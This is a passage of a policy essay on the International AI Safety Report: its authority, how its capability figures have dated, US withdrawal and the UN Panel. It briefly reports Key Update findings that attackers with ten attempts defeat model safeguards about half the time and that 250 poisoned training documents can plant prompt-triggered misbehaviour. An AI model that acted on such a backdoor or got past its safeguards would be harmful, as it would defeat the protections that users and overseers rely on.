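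He calls the Report the best synthesis of evidence available for AI policy and wants it to stay that way. The Report can convey existing agreement, but it takes more than a hundred people many months to produce, and he does not think it should also try to bring researchers to agreement. He rules out the AI summits for that role because they are too political. At the 2023 summit, the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, called for action on "the full spectrum of AI risk". In 2025 her successor, J.D. Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety.

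Bommasani's candidate is NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that drew more than 16,000 people in 2024. He argues that broad participation would make the process legitimate among scientists and that the conference's reputation would make the result credible to everyone else. His model is the IPCC, whose authors meet repeatedly and reason their way to agreement instead of voting. Where they can't agree, they use calibrated terms to show the remaining uncertainty.

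Bommasani expects readers to object that AI researchers disagree too much. He replies that they need not agree on everything, and that his proposed trials would make debate and uncertainty central. The trials could help where researchers have been misunderstanding each other. They are less promising for disagreements about the pace of progress, where the main problem is a lack of evidence, which meetings cannot supply. Meetings can also make participants overconfident, which the IPCC warns about in its guidance.

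Bommasani also expects the objection that policy is not NeurIPS's business. A bigger difficulty is that the conference depends heavily on funding from the AI industry, which Bommasani acknowledges and suggests managing in much the same way as conflicts of interest in paper review. But when the question is how to regulate its sponsors, the conference cannot step aside as a reviewer can from a friend's paper. Expertise is also a problem, because some of the disputed questions, such as how AI affects wages, belong mainly to economists.

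The IPCC is also an awkward model for separating the two jobs, because its authors summarise the evidence and work out what they agree on in the same meetings. If climate scientists reach agreement by arguing over a draft, the Report's writers may already be doing some of what Bommasani wants, and this may have produced the "convergence" they claimed in 2026. He could fairly answer that about thirty writers, all appointed by one Chair, are too few to speak for a whole field.

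## What authority the Report can claim

A report can have authority without representing the views of a whole field. It has scientific authority if it is the best summary of the evidence, political standing if governments back it, and practical effect if somebody acts on it. A report can have some of these without the others. Only one government commissioned the Stern Review, for example, yet the UN drew on it.

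In his foreword to the 2026 edition, Bengio calls the Report "the most rigorous assessment of AI capabilities, risks, and risk management available". Bommasani has praised the series in similar terms, though both men worked on it. The claim may well be true when an edition comes out, but it does not stay true indefinitely. Later in the edition, Bengio and colleagues concede that reviews like theirs are "static snapshots", and that nobody maintains a complete, continuously updated synthesis of what AI can do.

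### The o3 note

Writing on the first full edition ended on 5 December 2024. Later that month, OpenAI announced test results for o3 that were well above those of any earlier model in programming, abstract reasoning and science. The edition was due out in January, so Bengio added a note saying that progress might stay fast or speed up. The note appears before the key findings.

Bengio thought the results showed a way past some earlier limits. Developers could give a model more computing power while it worked on a problem, a method called inference scaling. This makes a model more expensive to use, but he pointed out that costs were coming down, citing R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released.

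In the note, Bengio also asked readers of the risk assessments to remember that AI had gained capabilities since the writers finished. He listed cyberattacks, biological attacks, jobs, loss of control and energy use among the subjects that the results might affect, and these make up a large part of the edition. He couldn't say how any of those assessments should change, because there was no public information about how o3 handled open-ended work.

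Adding the note was sensible, and line-by-line approval would hardly have allowed it in time. Even so, ministers received the work of 96 experts with a warning from the Chair that events had already made parts of it out of date.

### The Key Updates of 2025

The first Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* appeared in October, nine months after the report. By then the evidence had largely confirmed Bengio's reading of o3. Developers had made many of their biggest gains by training models to reason in steps and giving them more computing power for that reasoning, rather than by building larger models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in over 100 subjects, the best models of August 2025 answered about 26% correctly, compared with less than 5% for models from early 2024. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, the top score rose from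 about 40% to over 60% in less than a year.

The Report also gave reasons for caution. In one study, scores on reasoning tests fell by as much as 65% when researchers rephrased the questions. Overall employment and wages had barely changed.

The second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* followed in November and dealt with safeguards. Attackers with ten tries could still get past a model's defences about half the time. As few as 250 malicious documents in the training data could make a model misbehave in response to particular prompts. But the number of companies with a published framework for managing the risks of their most advanced models had more than doubled during the year, to at least 12.

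These updates cut the longest wait between publications from about a year to about nine months. That is a modest gain in a field where, by Bengio's own account, weeks can matter, and each update covered only part of a full edition's scope.

### How the 2026 edition has aged

The 2026 edition draws on evidence published before December 2025. A year later, its figures for the length of task that AI can complete were badly out of date. Researchers measure this length by how long the task takes a skilled person, and the result depends heavily on the success rate required. Bengio and colleagues report that the best systems succeeded 50% of the time on software tasks of just over two hours, and 80% of the time on tasks of about 25 to 30 minutes. The "half an hour" in the edition's summary of recent developments is the 80% figure.

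Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found in November 2026 that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours half the time (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). That is roughly twelve times the earlier figure of just over two hours. The half-hour figure is not comparable because it uses a different success rate. Even the twelvefold gain is inexact, since METR had moved to a new set of harder tasks, which probably makes the real gain larger.

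The edition's trend line is also out of date. Bengio and colleagues wrote that the length of task agents could complete with 80% success had been doubling about every seven months. In October 2025, the first Key Update put the length at 50% success at over two hours. At the seven-month rate, that figure would have reached about eight hours by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues now put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. An official who had used the February edition to plan for the end of the year would have expected agents to handle tasks about a third as long as they actually could.

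Part of the edition's account of AI agents still holds, however. Bengio and colleagues judged that AI could not yet reliably automate long or complex tasks, and a system that succeeds half the time does not contradict that judgment. They also called a dramatic acceleration plausible, but the range of possibilities they gave was so wide that it excluded little. The edition's precise figures are more useful to a planner, but they have gone out of date.

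The count of users has held up better, partly because it was imprecise. The edition gives "at least 700 million" weekly users of leading AI systems in one place and "almost a billion" people using general-purpose AI in another. By late 2026, more than a billion people used AI, which is substantial growth from the first figure but hardly any from the second.

### New evidence and checked evidence

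To stay current, the Report uses research that few people have had time to check, much of it from companies. It marks a work with an asterisk if an AI company published it or if most of its authors work for such companies. This is helpful, but the rule doesn't cover academic papers that rely entirely on a company's data or have exactly half their authors in industry.

The Report seems to have no equivalent mark for work that has not been peer-reviewed. Readers can usually work this out by checking where each paper in the reference list appeared, but most ministers' staff won't. A second symbol would take the writers little effort and would show readers which findings other scientists had examined before the writers relied on them.

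Another doubt about the Report's scientific authority concerns the kinds of evidence its writers look for. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) responds to the first full edition from the viewpoint of system safety, a branch of engineering that studies how accidents arise from the way people, organisations and machines interact. The paper credits the edition with describing competitive pressure and the gap between what companies and governments know, but criticises it for then concentrating on technical ways to reduce risk. It also warns against confusing reliability with safety. A hospital's AI system could always do what its designers specified and still harm patients if the designers had misunderstood how doctors would use it.

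The 2026 edition partly addresses this complaint. The chapter previously called "Technical approaches to risk management" is now called "Risk management" and has a new section on society's ability to absorb harm. Bengio and colleagues don't say whether the criticism prompted the change.

### What "backed by" means

*2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the press release from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, describes the 2026 edition as "backed by" the Panel. It puts the number of countries and organisations that nominated Panel members at more than 30, which includes the UN, the EU and the OECD. The edition states that the Panel "provided technical feedback only", and its disclaimer adds that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. "Backed by" therefore does not mean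 that more than 30 governments endorse the findings, though a hurried reader could easily take it that way.

The 29 governments backed the Report by each choosing someone to comment on drafts and letting that person's name appear. This is much weaker than approving a summary line by line, but it still has some political meaning, as the United States showed by withdrawing.

The January 2025 edition listed an official from the US Department of Commerce on the Panel, and the government's list of July 2025 still included an American. Both Key Updates that autumn gave the number of countries as 30. The February 2026 edition listed the same countries except the United States. Bengio confirmed that the United States had given feedback on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. Governments do not approve the text, so "signing" presumably meant leaving the American nominee's name on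 it.

The reasons are unknown, and the Department of Commerce did not answer a journalist's request for comment. The administration may have disliked the content, or it may have been withdrawing from international commitments in general, since in January it had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports a speech in June by Jacob Helberg, an under-secretary of state, who rejected a global governance framework for AI and urged governments to treat the technology as an opportunity. The speech fits a general withdrawal, but Helberg gave it four months later, and he was discussing governance, not a summary of research. The US government also commented on drafts of the Report, which suggests it had some interest in it.

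The United States' withdrawal did not change or delay the text, which is an advantage of a process without vetoes. But it is a larger political loss than one name out of 30 would usually be. Most of the leading AI developers are American, so the US government is best placed to impose requirements on them. China, where most of the other leading developers are based, stayed on the list.

### Tracing an effect on policy

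The Report's most visible use is at the AI summits. The British minister Kanishka Narayan wrote in his foreword that the 2026 summit in India would showcase the latest edition. In an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio said he did not expect treaties from the meeting, but thought that such events helped countries to coordinate informally. He also said that the slow progress on managing risks "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers".

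The Report's effect on law is harder to establish. Bengio and colleagues note that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn voluntary safety practices into legal requirements, but they do not credit the Report with this, and lawmakers had many other sources of advice. A citation in a bill would be weak evidence of influence, because officials often cite a respected document to support something they had already decided. A regulator adopting one of the Report's definitions, or changing a plan because of one of its findings, would be stronger evidence.

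The Report and the European Union's AI Act define at least one central term differently. The Report uses "systemic risks" to mean risks from the widespread use of AI across society, such as effects on jobs, while the Act uses the term for risks of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Report notes the difference in a footnote, but a European official who wants to apply its findings on systemic risk must first work out how they relate to the Act's definition.

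### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe the choice facing policymakers as an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts early may lock in rules that are ineffective or harmful. If it waits for conclusive evidence, AI may cause harm in the meantime. The Report is meant to ease the dilemma by setting out what researchers know and where the gaps are.

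A list of gaps can also serve as an excuse to wait. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, one of the Report's writers, and his co-authors David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell accept that good policy needs evidence but argue that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks. They also argue that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They conclude that regulation should begin by helping people to identify and study the risks of AI.

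This is a good answer to part of the dilemma. Requiring developers to report incidents or disclose test results does little lasting damage if the risks turn out to be small, and gives governments evidence sooner if they are large. The approach does not settle when a government should move from collecting evidence to restricting what developers do, and most of the political conflict is about that.

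The Report makes no specific policy recommendations, so it cannot recommend disclosure rules. But some of the evidence is slow to emerge because companies are holding it, and Bengio and colleagues give a reason for such rules when they write that developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves.

Developers have faced the dilemma too. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could not rule out that their new models might help someone create biological weapons, so they released them with extra safeguards instead of waiting for proof either way. The second Key Update describes this as a precaution, based on the companies' own tests rather than on an international assessment.

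### The UN Panel

The UN General Assembly created a second assessment body, the UN Panel, in August 2025. The Assembly appoints the panel's members on the Secretary-General's recommendation. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

| | The Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Governments at the Bletchley summit, 2023 | UN General Assembly, 2025 |
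| Subject | General-purpose AI, with a focus on emerging risks since 2026 | Opportunities, risks and effects of AI more broadly |
| People | Over 100 contributors; the Chair picks the writers | 40 members from all five UN regions |
| Output | A full edition about once a year, plus Key Updates in 2025 | An annual report, starting with a preliminary one in July 2026 |

According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the preliminary report argues that policymakers need scientific evidence to govern AI, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. This argument is very close to the evidence dilemma and may be the clearest sign of the Report's influence on another official body, although Bengio could have brought the idea with him.

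Critics object that the preliminary report's framing hides who is responsible for AI. Its main finding, that evidence "arrives" too late, could make the delay sound as if no one caused it, even though companies decide when to release a model and how much to disclose about it. The Report's account of the evidence dilemma is open to the same objection, though the Report does discuss developers' incentives elsewhere.

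Others question the UN Panel's independence from the industry. Ahmed (2026) reports in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose technology it assesses. Such ties make full disclosure more important, though they do not show that any finding is wrong. The Report is also vulnerable here, because it lists its contributors' affiliations but not their funding.

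The Report is meant to cover frontier AI and the UN Panel a wider field, but they overlap more than this division suggests. Tucker and colleagues complained that the UN Panel's first report also concentrated on frontier AI, and the same person chairs both bodies. If both reach the same conclusion, their agreement does not count as two independent confirmations.

The UN Panel's advantage is political, because it answers to a body in which every UN member has a seat, including the many countries that have never had a nominee on the Report's Expert Advisory Panel. The United States has kept some contact with the UN's work. Brookings reports that at the meeting where the UN Panel presented its findings, an American official spoke about adoption and economic growth, while the European Union's representative stressed the need for a credible and independent scientific baseline. But a broad membership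 does not guarantee influence. Oweke warns that scientific bodies serving governments lose authority when they fail to balance political legitimacy with scientific credibility.

Demand for such a body seems to be growing. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, up from three in 2017. UN Secretary-General António Guterres was due to co-host an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November to help countries that lack the capacity to keep up with the risks. These countries probably have the most to gain from a shared assessment, because few of them can afford their own AI institute. Barbados is not among the 29 countries that nominated someone for the Report's 2026 edition.
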